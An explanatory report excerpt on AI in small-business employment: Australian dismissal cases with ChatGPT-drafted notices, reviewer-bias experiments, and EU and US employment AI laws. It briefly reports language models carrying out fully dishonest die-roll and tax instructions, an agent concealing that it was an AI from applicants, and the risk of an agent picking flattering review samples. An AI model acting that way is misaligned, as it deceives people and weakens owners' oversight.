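In Australia, a dismissal for genuine redundancy cannot be unfair. A redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, has met any duty to consult, and had no reasonable way to redeploy the worker. Lord was covered by an award (a set of minimum conditions for an industry) that required consultation about major changes before a final decision. *Redundancy consultation obligations* (Smeaton, Reddicliffe and MacDonald, 2026) discusses a later Full Bench ruling that consultation duties apply equally to small businesses.

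Commissioner Redford accepted that the owner had genuine business reasons for cutting the job, but the email announced a decision the owner had already made. When asked about the wording, the owner said that he was not a native English speaker and that ChatGPT might not have captured his meaning. HRD's *Owner used ChatGPT to draft redundancy notice and blamed language barrier* explains that Redford rejected this because the owner had confirmed the decision repeatedly in later emails and in his evidence. The owner had also conceded that consultation could at most have given Lord more time. ChatGPT's draft had apparently conveyed his position accurately, and a gentler one would only have hidden that he had already decided.

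Australian law requires the Commission to consider a firm's size and its lack of personnel specialists. Redford did so, but distinguished ignorance caused by a lack of expertise from a failure of "basic decency", a phrase quoted in CG Law's *Dismissed by ChatGPT*. The owner of a small business may well not know that an award requires consultation before the decision. But Lord had worked for the business for nearly five years, and she and the owner were both at work on the day he sent the email. He could have taken her aside and explained what he was thinking without help from a personnel specialist.

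The commissioner found the dismissal unfair and awarded one week's pay, $1,162 before tax, plus a pension contribution. Proper consultation would have taken about a week, and the job would have ended anyway. Lord's next job paid about $450 a week, so the award covered little of what she lost. Redford also held her partly responsible for the breakdown of talks about other roles, because she had raised discrimination and legal action early. The sum is a small deterrent, though an owner preparing for a hearing will probably lose more than that in working time.

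Having an AI agent hold the consultation would not have solved the owner's problem, because consultation requires someone who might still change the plan. The agent could have collected and summarized Lord's objections, but it could not have filled that role.

### A notice of abandonment by text message

A law firm in Perth had got into similar trouble a year earlier. Daniel O'Hurley, a legal assistant at Cornerstone Legal, was away with a migraine on March 6 and 7, 2024. According to CCIWA's *ChatGPT at centre of unfair dismissal case*, he contacted one of the firm's directors on both mornings and had medical certificates. Another director, Tim Houweling, did not know this. He was "upset and frustrated" and sent O'Hurley a long text message drafted with ChatGPT (Neilson, 2024, *Legal assistant says he was fired in ChatGPT text message*).

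The message was headed "Notice of Employment Termination Due to Abandonment". The firm argued that O'Hurley had abandoned his job, which would mean he had ended the employment himself. The workplace writer Toten reports that the Commission held that the message was a dismissal and that the firm could not withdraw it without his agreement. O'Hurley could therefore pursue a claim under Australia's "general protections", which bar dismissal for reasons such as a temporary absence through illness. In this ruling, the Commission did not decide whether the firm had dismissed him for such a reason.

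Toten attributes the case mainly to poor communication between the two directors, which is fair, since ChatGPT had no access to the messages on another director's phone. But it made it easy for an angry manager to send a formal legal notice within minutes. Without it, Houweling might have spent an hour on the wording and mentioned the matter to his colleague in the meantime.

ChatGPT did not choose whom to dismiss in either case. If an agent had recommended the dismissals, the employers would have had the same duties and would also have had to explain a longer record.

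### What the owner typed

HRD's *Internal miscommunication leads to alleged 'abandonment of employment'* reports that the Perth director admitted generating the message with ChatGPT, so the Commission did not need his chat history to establish it. Such a history could matter a great deal in other disputes. Saved chats are documents, and courts and tribunals can order a party to hand over relevant ones. Documents handed over this way do not automatically become evidence, so a worker who finds a useful prompt still has to submit it. In Anwar's case, the Federal Court explained that material Uber had produced under compulsion was not necessarily part of the evidence before the decision-maker.

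The finished letter shows what the employer wanted the worker to read. The prompt may show what the employer wanted, and when. These are invented examples:

| Prompt | How it could be used in a dispute |
|---|---|
| "List questions for a meeting on whether we still need a supervisor" | By the owner, to show that the decision was still open |
| "Write a letter telling our supervisor her job is going" | By the worker, to show that the decision came before any consultation |
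| "She keeps taking sick days. Give me a reason to let her go" | By the worker, to show that the stated reason was an excuse |

The third prompt would be especially damaging under the general protections, because the employer has to prove that the prohibited reason played no part. Confidential advice from a lawyer is usually privileged, so the other side cannot demand to see it. An owner who asks a chatbot the same question should not count on that protection, because a chatbot is not a lawyer.

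An AI agent's decision record contains far more than a single chat and may include months of instructions, some of which the owner wrote late at night after a bad shift. Keeping no record is also risky. In one of the Uber cases, the company said it had done a review but gave the Commission no evidence of what the review involved. Uber did better in FairWork Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), where its records supported a complaint that a driver had been intoxicated. The driver, who had completed more than 16,000 trips, lost his claim.

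The Geelong owner told the Commission that he had put the redundancy in writing to have clear evidence of each step, but the record showed that he had skipped the consultation. An owner can't fix this problem by writing less down, because records also protect an employer who followed a fair process. Deleting chats once a dispute has begun is worse, because it can be unlawful and a tribunal may assume that the missing messages would have hurt the employer's case.

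Since October 20, 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a Commission case has had to disclose it and check the content, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*. Witness evidence must also reflect what the witness knows, in their own words. An owner therefore can't have the agent that recommended a dismissal write the statement defending it without disclosing that.

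### If they had worked in Texas

In most American states, Lord would probably have had no claim over how she lost her job, and Ayyub's rating would have been a lawful reason to remove him. Employment there is at will, as it was at Luna's shop in California, so Lord's employer would not have had to consult her first. A contract or union agreement can add protections. Employment law does not cover contractors like Ayyub unless a court reclassifies them as employees, and they depend mainly on their contract with the platform.

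Discrimination is still unlawful, and so is retaliation, such as dismissing someone for reporting unpaid wages. Records matter in these cases for a different reason than in Australia. The American employer does not have to prove that it followed a fair process, but once it gives a reason for the dismissal, the worker can use records to try to show that the reason is false. An attendance policy like Luna's, which the agent ignored for months, would help a worker who said that lateness was only an excuse. The sick-days prompt would be useful evidence in a state that protects sick leave.

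California's rules for app-based drivers are closer to the Australian process. Proposition 22, a state law that voters approved in 2020, requires platforms to provide an appeals process for deactivated drivers. Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber on April 20, 2026, alleging that it had ignored this requirement (Wallace, 2026, *Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*). The group says that drivers lose access without learning why and cannot challenge the decision.

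## Experiments on people who review or delegate to AI

Lawmakers in California, Australia and the EU gave workers a right to human review because they expected people to catch some of the software's mistakes. Court cases rarely test whether reviewers do. A judge can ask whether someone read a driver's file, but can't rerun the case without a reviewer to see if the result changes. Researchers can approximate this by giving similar people the same files with different AI advice, or none. Andon Labs compared seven models this way when it replayed Luna's decision, and other researchers have compared the people who check such decisions.

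### Choosing applicants after the AI has chosen

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to choose job applicants to interview. Participants got a job description, five résumés and four minutes to pick three candidates. Two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Names and club memberships signaled race. The 16 jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner.

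The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias. The moderate level copied the bias they had measured in three language models designed for matching texts. At the severe level, the AI recommended candidates of only one race. These are the estimates for the better-paid jobs:

| What participants saw | Chance of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 49% |
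| Balanced recommendations | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 75% |
| Moderate bias toward non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates recommended | 9% |

Participants followed the bias in both directions, so their own racial preferences can't explain much of the result. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often shifted toward them. This matters because most employers rely on human review as their safeguard. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said they never reject anyone without human review.

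Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence should change your mind. The Washington result is a slightly different problem, because the résumés gave participants no reason to disagree with the recommendation. Participants had to choose three of four equally good candidates, and the recommendation served as a tie-breaker. Each choice was defensible on its own, and the discrimination showed only when someone added up hundreds of choices, which a small employer can rarely do.

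The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted bad advice about ability. The participants also made hypothetical choices, and some paid little attention. The researchers discarded the 15% of original trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which used data from a real recruitment platform, found that recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than those an AI matching system produced alone. More deliberation by the recruiters led to fairer lists. Kaya works for the Danish job site Jobindex. One likely reason the results differ from Washington's is that recruiters searching by hand saw no recommendation. Gender bias may also work differently from racial bias.

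### Giving the AI a name and a job title

Andon Labs calls its agents Luna and Mona and describes them as managers. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) at Boston University and the consulting firm BCG tested whether labels like these change how carefully people check the agents' work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in personnel and finance, 23% of whom said their organization listed AI agents on an organization or workflow chart.

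About a week later, managers had 20 minutes to check up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, and others that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them. They told a third group that the author was a human employee called Alex. The documents were identical, so the experiment tested the effect of the label rather than any particular AI model.

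Across the 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome. It mattered only to managers whose organizations already had AI agents on a chart:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | About 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review when it could cost them money | 50% | About 72% |
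| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | About 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | About 27% |

These managers checked less well and more often wanted someone else to check too. In a large company, the second reviewer may find the errors. The owner of a six-person business has nobody to pass the document to, so if the owner checked it the same way, that weaker check would be the only one.

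If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, it had only about 190 people, or about 60 for each label. Their employers had also chosen to put AI on the chart, and may differ from other employers in ways the researchers could not fully rule out. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) does not mention this limit and reports that, in a study of more than 1,200 managers, 18% fewer errors were found. The draft gives a 16% fall in accuracy, for the subgroup only. Charts that include AI are most common in large firms, and there are no separate results for small ones.

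The shift in responsibility fits what managers say at work. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a company where people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when an AI agent named Kevin makes an error. That question should go to whoever gave the agent the task. An owner loses nothing by calling the agent "the ordering software" and writing a person's name beside each of its jobs.

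### What people ask a machine to do

Owners also affect the result before any review, when they write the instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which people privately roll a die and report the number. A reported one pays one cent, a reported six pays six cents, and nobody can check the report. In the first study, 597 participants either reported ten rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them.

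| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers personally | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction makes it morally easier to cheat, because people can get the dishonest result without explicitly asking for it.

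Owners make a similar change when they replace a rota program's rules with a goal such as "keep wages under $4,000 a week". The comparison is imperfect because lying is the only way to earn more in the die game, so turning the dial toward profit is close to a request to cheat. A restaurant can cut its wage bill honestly or by shaving minutes off timesheets, and an owner who set only the target might never ask which method the agent used.

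In the third study, which used language models, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for human and machine agents, and hired 975 others to act as the human agents. When the instruction was to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. In a further study, participants could hide earnings from a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, the human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, compared with about 60% to 95% for the models. Many of the human agents refused even though refusing cost them money.

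Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages may be quite wrong for the agents that businesses use in late 2026. The behavior of the people in the experiment is a better guide. A bookkeeper who won't alter the timesheets is a control on the owner, and the business loses that control if an obedient agent takes over the payroll. Participants asked machines for no more cheating than they asked of humans in the die game, and for only slightly more in the tax task, so the main danger is that agents are less likely than people to refuse a bad instruction.

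### Working for an algorithm

How staff react to an algorithmic manager seems to depend on the task. In a 2018 online experiment, Min Kyung Lee described workplace decisions to participants and varied whether a manager or an algorithm had made them. When the decision was about assigning or scheduling work, participants thought the two were about equally fair. When it was about hiring or evaluating people, they trusted the algorithm less and felt worse about its decisions, partly because they thought it lacked intuition. People had less experience of capable AI then, so attitudes may have softened. Participants also judged written scenarios rather than working under an algorithm, so the results are weak evidence of how staff would react to one.

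Job applicants who object to an employer's use of AI can withdraw. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) had participants compare hiring processes in which an AI decided alone, advised a person, or screened applicants before a person decided. About 75% said an AI had already evaluated them before. The more participants accepted an employer's right to use AI in this way, the less likely they were to say they would withdraw their application (a correlation of −0.46). On average, though, the intention to withdraw was only 2.52 on a five-point scale.

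There is much less evidence on staff who have worked under an AI agent for months. The employees at Andon Market disagreed about the experience, and a staff of three is too small to generalize from. Wiles and colleagues found that managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee trusted their organization's use of AI less and worried more about their jobs. This is only a correlation, but it is another reason for owners not to give an agent a job title.

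An owner could reasonably hold performance reviews in person and let an agent draft the rota. Staff would probably accept that division more readily, but surveys of attitudes cannot show whether it would also make the decisions more accurate.

### AI interviews, human offers

The strongest evidence for delegation comes from an experiment with real jobs. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits entry-level customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European clients. They randomly divided 67,056 applications into three groups. Human recruiters interviewed the first group, an AI voice agent interviewed the second, and applicants in the third could choose either.

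The voice agent, Anna AI, ran on a large language model and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

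| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer (13,557) | AI interviewer (40,103) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

PSG's recruiters had mostly expected the AI to do no better than they did, and many expected it to do worse. The AI interviews led to more job offers and more people starting work, but those who started were no more likely to still be there a month later. About 82% stayed in each group (626 of 763 after human interviews and 2,172 of 2,653 after AI interviews). Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% advantage in retention among people who had accepted an offer and started, but that advantage applies to everyone who accepted, including those who never started. A revised version of the paper by Jabarian and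 Henkel (2026) adds that the hired workers' productivity did not decline.

When applicants could choose, 78% chose to be interviewed by the AI. Those with lower test scores were more likely to do so, and Jabarian suggests that the AI's constant availability was part of the appeal. In a survey that 14% of the invited applicants completed, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by people. Those interviewed by the AI also found the conversation less natural. Luna had not disclosed that it was an AI, to avoid losing good candidates, but at PSG, where the agent disclosed this immediately, only about 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. Another 7% had technical failures.

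Having the AI conduct interviews while recruiters made the decisions may explain part of the success. The AI gave the recruiters no ranking or recommendation to follow. It also asked its questions more consistently than human interviewers did. Its interviews covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible topics, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers, who ended far more interviews early. The recruiters also had the test results, and they relied more on the language scores when the AI had done the interview.

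But this explanation is unproven, because people made the offers in every group. Testing it would have required a fourth group in which the AI also decided who got offers. People also don't always defer too much to AI. Jabarian and Henkel cite research in which judges frequently overrode AI recommendations and radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. *Better Together* (2025) supports the narrower point that AI interviews produce useful information. In its two experiments, finalists chosen with the help of AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen by résumé.

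A small employer would gain less, because the increase is about one more offer per 100 applicants, which an owner with 20 applicants would not notice. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones, which uses up some of the time saved. Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best. After the study he took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, although the company had no role in the analysis. The most useful lesson for a café is probably to let the agent ask every applicant the same questions and give the owner the transcripts without a score.

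### Seventeen hours of checking

Reading transcripts for one vacancy is manageable, but checking everything an agent does is much harder. Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions a week and gets ten of them (5%) wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes misses two, and one who catches 10% misses nine. Reviewing all 200 decisions at five minutes each takes 16 hours and 40 minutes, so the first reviewer spends about two hours per mistake found, and the second spends the whole time to find one.

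The owner could instead review only the irreversible decisions and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 20 of the 200 decisions are irreversible, and mistakes are equally common in both kinds. Reviewing those and another 20 chosen at random takes three hours and 20 minutes.

| Review | Hours a week | Irreversible mistakes left | Reversible mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
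| All 200, catching 80% | 16.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| All 200, catching 10% | 16.7 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 20 irreversible and 20 at random, catching 80% | 3.3 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

Selective review stops as many irreversible mistakes as careful full review, in a fifth of the time. It misses most reversible mistakes, so it makes sense only if someone will notice those later and can correct them with little time or money. For example, preventing a wrong $12 refund doesn't justify two hours of checking. If the reviewer gets tired and starts approving everything, full review may stop fewer irreversible mistakes than selective review.

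Checking the random sample catches less than one mistake a week on average, but it can also reveal a rise in the error rate. If a model update raised the error rate from 5% to 20%, the expected number of mistakes found would rise from 0.8 to 3.2 a week, and the chance of finding at least one in the first week would be about 97% (1 − 0.84^20). The sample needs to be random because an agent that picks its own examples could leave out its worst work.

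Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If the careful reviewer wrongly reversed 5% of the 190 correct decisions, that would add 9.5 mistakes to the two left over, for a total of 11.5, which is more than with no review. An owner who often overrules the agent should check later who was right.

Reviewers can stop checking for rational reasons, without being biased or lazy. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model of how rational workers use AI, in which tiny differences in their ability to verify its output can lead to sharply different behavior. Some workers in the model over-delegate and check less even as the AI gets better at the task. Similarly, an owner who has found no mistakes in a month of checking has a sensible reason to skip the next week, but may then miss an expensive one.

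Dismissals and rejections of job applicants should be treated as irreversible and require prior approval, as contracts and deletions do. Even if the owner later reverses the decision, the person may already have lost income or taken another job. EU law may also require meaningful human review of each dismissal or rejection, and checking a random sample would not meet that requirement.

### Ways to make reviewers better

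As a possible remedy, the Washington team had some participants first take an implicit association test, a sorting exercise that measures unconscious links between, for example, race and social status. The university reported that this cut bias by 13%. In the paper, Wilson and colleagues more cautiously describe the 13% as a shift toward candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The test takes only five minutes, but the experiment does not show that its effect would last until the next vacancy.

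Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice has better support, though from a different task. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People were less likely to accept wrong advice when the design forced them to think, such as by requiring an initial answer before the advice appeared, than when it displayed the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. The Washington participants also made their first choices without AI advice, but the researchers used those choices only as a baseline for other scenarios, so this did not test the remedy.

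An owner can use the method by reading the attendance file and writing down "warning" or "no action" before opening the agent's recommendation. Because this takes longer, an owner might save it for decisions about people's jobs.

Explanations from the AI are a less reliable remedy. Wilson and colleagues review earlier studies in which explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance, depending on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task. Köbis and colleagues tested warnings to the AI. A general reminder about honesty helped somewhat. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions. An owner would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty to write such bans, and some models still disobeyed them.

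Wiles and colleagues sensibly recommend making a named person responsible for each agent and setting standards for review, but their experiment did not test either measure. None of these experiments followed one reviewer and one agent for long enough to see whether the reviewer's attention fades after the agent has made hundreds of correct decisions.

Small firms are nearly absent from this research. The closest work is *The Hiring at Top Startups Study (2025)*, a registered survey experiment that asked people at start-ups how likely they would be to let AI handle a customer inquiry alone. Buteau, in *AI delegation is a management choice, not a capability test*, describes results that appear to come from this experiment. Founders who read optimistic information about AI became about four percentage points more willing to let it handle the inquiry alone than those who read pessimistic information.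 This result measures what founders intend to delegate and provides little evidence of how well they would check the AI's work.

Owners can measure how well they review an agent's decisions. Airport security companies insert images of weapons into scans of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. A shop manager could slip five wrong decisions a month into the owner's review queue and block the agent from carrying them out. If the owner has caught only four of the 20 after four months, spending more hours on review is unlikely to help much, and the agent needs a lower spending limit or fewer permissions.

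## Employment AI laws and their exemptions for small employers

Lawmakers have tried to make employers careful mostly by requiring notices, records, audits and competent human oversight. No law requires owners to test their own attention with planted mistakes. Five laws matter most to a small employer in Europe or the United States that uses AI to hire, assess or dismiss people. Two had not yet taken effect in early December 2026.

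| Law | Smallest employer covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, employment rules | Any size | Human oversight, logs for at least six months, notice to workers and applicants | National authorities | December 2, 2027 |
| California civil rights rules | 5 employees | No discriminatory use of automated systems, records for four years | Civil Rights Department, private lawsuits | October 1, 2025 |
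| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | 1 employee | Notice of AI use, no discriminatory effect | Department of Human Rights, private lawsuits | January 1, 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Any size | Yearly bias audit, published results, notice to candidates | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | January 2023, enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Any size | Notice, explanation of bad outcomes, human review on request, records for three years | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |

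Only California's rules exempt employers below a certain size, because they build on an older discrimination law that does.

### Why the older laws count employees

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal ban on race and sex discrimination at work, at first covered only employers with 100 or more employees. The threshold fell in steps to 25 by 1968, and Congress lowered it to the present 15 in 1972. The Americans with Disabilities Act also uses 15, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act uses 20. An employer generally reaches the threshold if it has that many people on its payroll in at least 20 weeks of the current or previous year. Part-time employees count in full, but a few extra staff hired only for Christmas do not put an employer over the threshold.

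States set their own minimum employee counts for coverage. California's employment discrimination law covers employers with at least five employees, or at least one for harassment claims, and the Illinois Human Rights Act generally covers employers with at least one. If Andon Labs' team of eight and the three people in Luna's shop all count as employees, the company has 11, which is enough for California's law but too few for Title VII.

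Section 1981, a federal law dating from 1866, bans race discrimination in making contracts, including employment contracts, and applies to employers of any size. The applicant has to prove intent, so the law is little help against software that disadvantages a group by accident.

An AI agent is not an employee, so it does not count toward any of these thresholds. A firm with 16 employees that replaces two with agents will eventually fall outside Title VII, even if one agent rejects more applicants in a week than the old office manager did in a year. Headcount used to be a reasonable guide to how many people an employer's decisions could affect, but agents make it a much poorer one.

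### The EU's postponed rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended for recruiting, deciding on promotion or dismissal, assigning tasks according to someone's behavior or traits, and monitoring performance. The European Commission gives the example of a firm that uses AI to screen apprentices' applications. An agent that gives Saturdays to the waiters with the best sales is probably high-risk too, though a program that fits shifts around staff availability probably is not.

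An owner who personally approves each decision still falls within the category. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, under draft Commission guidelines human involvement alone does not change a system's classification. At most, it may help show that the system does a narrow or preparatory task. Meaningful human review can, however, make Article 22 of the GDPR inapplicable.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of deployers' duties, an employer must follow the system's instructions, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system, manage its input data, and report risks and incidents. The employer must also inform affected workers, their representatives, and anyone subject to an AI-assisted decision. The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya requires employers to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs "under their control". Many small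 firms' logs are stored on the vendor's servers, so an owner should check before subscribing whether they can download the logs.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the employment rules to December 2, 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

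Most of the relief for small firms goes to companies that build AI. A small provider can use a simplified form for its technical documentation and scale its quality management system to its size. The regulation left deployers' duties in Article 26 unchanged, so a bakery with four staff will have the same oversight duty as a supermarket chain.

Small users do get lower maximum fines. The maximum fine for breaching deployers' duties is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. A restaurant with a turnover of €900,000 could be fined at most €27,000. The regulation also softened the duty to train staff in AI, which already applies to every employer that uses AI. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

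Some employers will be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. If a vendor puts a screening tool on the EU market before December 2, 2027, the duties apply only once the tool's design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same tool, so a firm that subscribes in 2028 could also be exempt. Vendors of AI agents replace the underlying language model every few months, and it is unclear which replacements count as significant design changes. A vendor that wants to stay exempt has some reason not to update an old tool, even when a newer model would make fewer mistakes.

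An owner who sets up a general-purpose assistant to score job applicants could take on many more legal duties than one who buys a hiring tool. Under the amended Act, set out in full in law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer becomes the legal provider of a system if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Using the assistant to score applicants could well be such a change. The owner would then need technical documentation, a risk management system and a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original vendor must normally help the new provider, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An owner should therefore check the assistant's terms for a clause about employment decisions.

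### California and Illinois

The California Civil Rights Council's rules apply existing discrimination law to automated decisions. They cover tools that only help a person decide, as well as tools that decide alone. An employer must keep the tool's input and output data for four years. It does not have to test for bias, but a court can consider whether it did, how recently, and how it responded to the results. Large employers can more easily afford this optional defense.

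Starting January 1, 2027, separate California privacy regulations will require notices about automated employment decisions. They mostly cover businesses with annual revenue above about $26 million or personal data on at least 100,000 people or households, so few 12-person firms will need to comply.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to ban AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, promotion, discipline, dismissal or conditions of employment. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* notes that the law requires employers to notify employees of AI use but doesn't specify what the notice should contain. The law left such details to the state's human rights department.

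The Illinois Department of Human Rights announced its proposed rules on May 15, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026). It withdrew them within weeks and canceled the hearing. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) explains that the duty to give notice remained in force. Illinois employers must therefore send notices without official guidance on what to include.

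An earlier draft is not law but is a useful guide to what a notice could contain. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it would have required the AI product's name, its purpose, the decisions it affects, the data it collects, the jobs concerned and a contact for questions. An owner could fit all of this into one paragraph of a job advertisement. The statute refers to notifying "an employee", which leaves some doubt about applicants, but it also lists recruitment among the uses that require notice. Notifying applicants as well is safer and takes almost no effort.

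Individuals can enforce the Illinois law themselves. In *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, SHRM, an association of personnel managers, describes two ways to do this under existing law: a discrimination charge and a civil lawsuit.

### New York City's audits

New York City's law covers tools that score or rank people for hiring or promotion, but not for dismissal. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using ratios like the one in the four-fifths rule. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

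The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might rely on that number in a discrimination lawsuit. The audit also does not cover age or disability, two of the grounds in Derek Mobley's case against Workday.

The city's rules let many employers conclude that the law doesn't apply to them. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override conclusions reached in other ways. On paper, the law doesn't cover an owner who treats the score as just one factor among several. But the University of Washington's experiments on biased recommendations suggest that people who believe they are weighing the score this way may still be following it.

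### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a much more demanding law in 2024. It required employers to manage the risk of discrimination and assess the impact of high-risk systems, but excused many employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff from the most expensive duties. The law never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on May 14.

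The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has no exemption for small employers. It applies when an automated output affects a decision about someone's employment and is more than a trivial factor in it, even if the output is only a ranking or recommendation that a person then approves. It excludes routine scheduling and tools that only summarize or organize information for a person to review, so it covers an agent that suggests dismissing a worker but not one that only lists the worker's late arrivals. It also doesn't protect people applying for freelance work, because it covers only jobs that create or may create an employer-employee relationship.

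An employer has to do the following:

1. Before using the system, tell people that it will play a part in the decision. A prominent public notice, such as a link beside the application form, is enough.
2. Within 30 days of a bad outcome, explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the system played, and how the person can find out more and exercise their rights.
3. On request, let the person correct wrong personal data, and offer meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".
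4. Keep records showing compliance for at least three years after the decision.

Colorado's scaled-back law still defines meaningful human review strictly. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". The restaurant owner in Utrecht who approved a dismissal between two orders would fail nearly all of these requirements. A small firm might argue that proper review is not commercially reasonable for it, and the law does not specify how much a firm's size should count. The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027.

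Colorado's law is more lenient than the EU's toward an owner who repurposes a general chatbot, because a firm that adapts a system for its own internal use does not become a developer. However, the chatbot's maker is not liable for discrimination if the owner used the product in a way the maker had not intended, documented or marketed, so the owner alone would be responsible for the outcome.

Under the Colorado law, when someone sues over discrimination, the court divides fault between the vendor and the employer. A contract clause that requires one to cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts is generally void. A Colorado employer therefore can't count on a vendor to indemnify it fully against hiring claims, but it can still buy insurance.

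Ogletree Deakins (2026) describes the new law as narrower in scope but broader in reach than the old one, because it gives rights to employees and applicants whom Colorado's privacy law excludes. The legislature in effect replaced heavy duties, from which small employers were exempt, with lighter duties that apply to everyone.

### The attempt to override state laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Lowenstein Sandler (2026) lists that order among the reasons Colorado's position was uncertain, along with the AI company xAI's lawsuit against the state's 2024 act and the state attorney general's decision not to enforce the act. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that the lawsuit could also delay the replacement.

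Only a court ruling that it is invalid or an act of Congress can override a state law. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An Illinois owner who ignores the notice duty because the federal government opposes state AI laws is therefore taking a risk. Even if Congress overrode the AI laws, ordinary state discrimination law would probably still apply.

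### A bicycle workshop in three places

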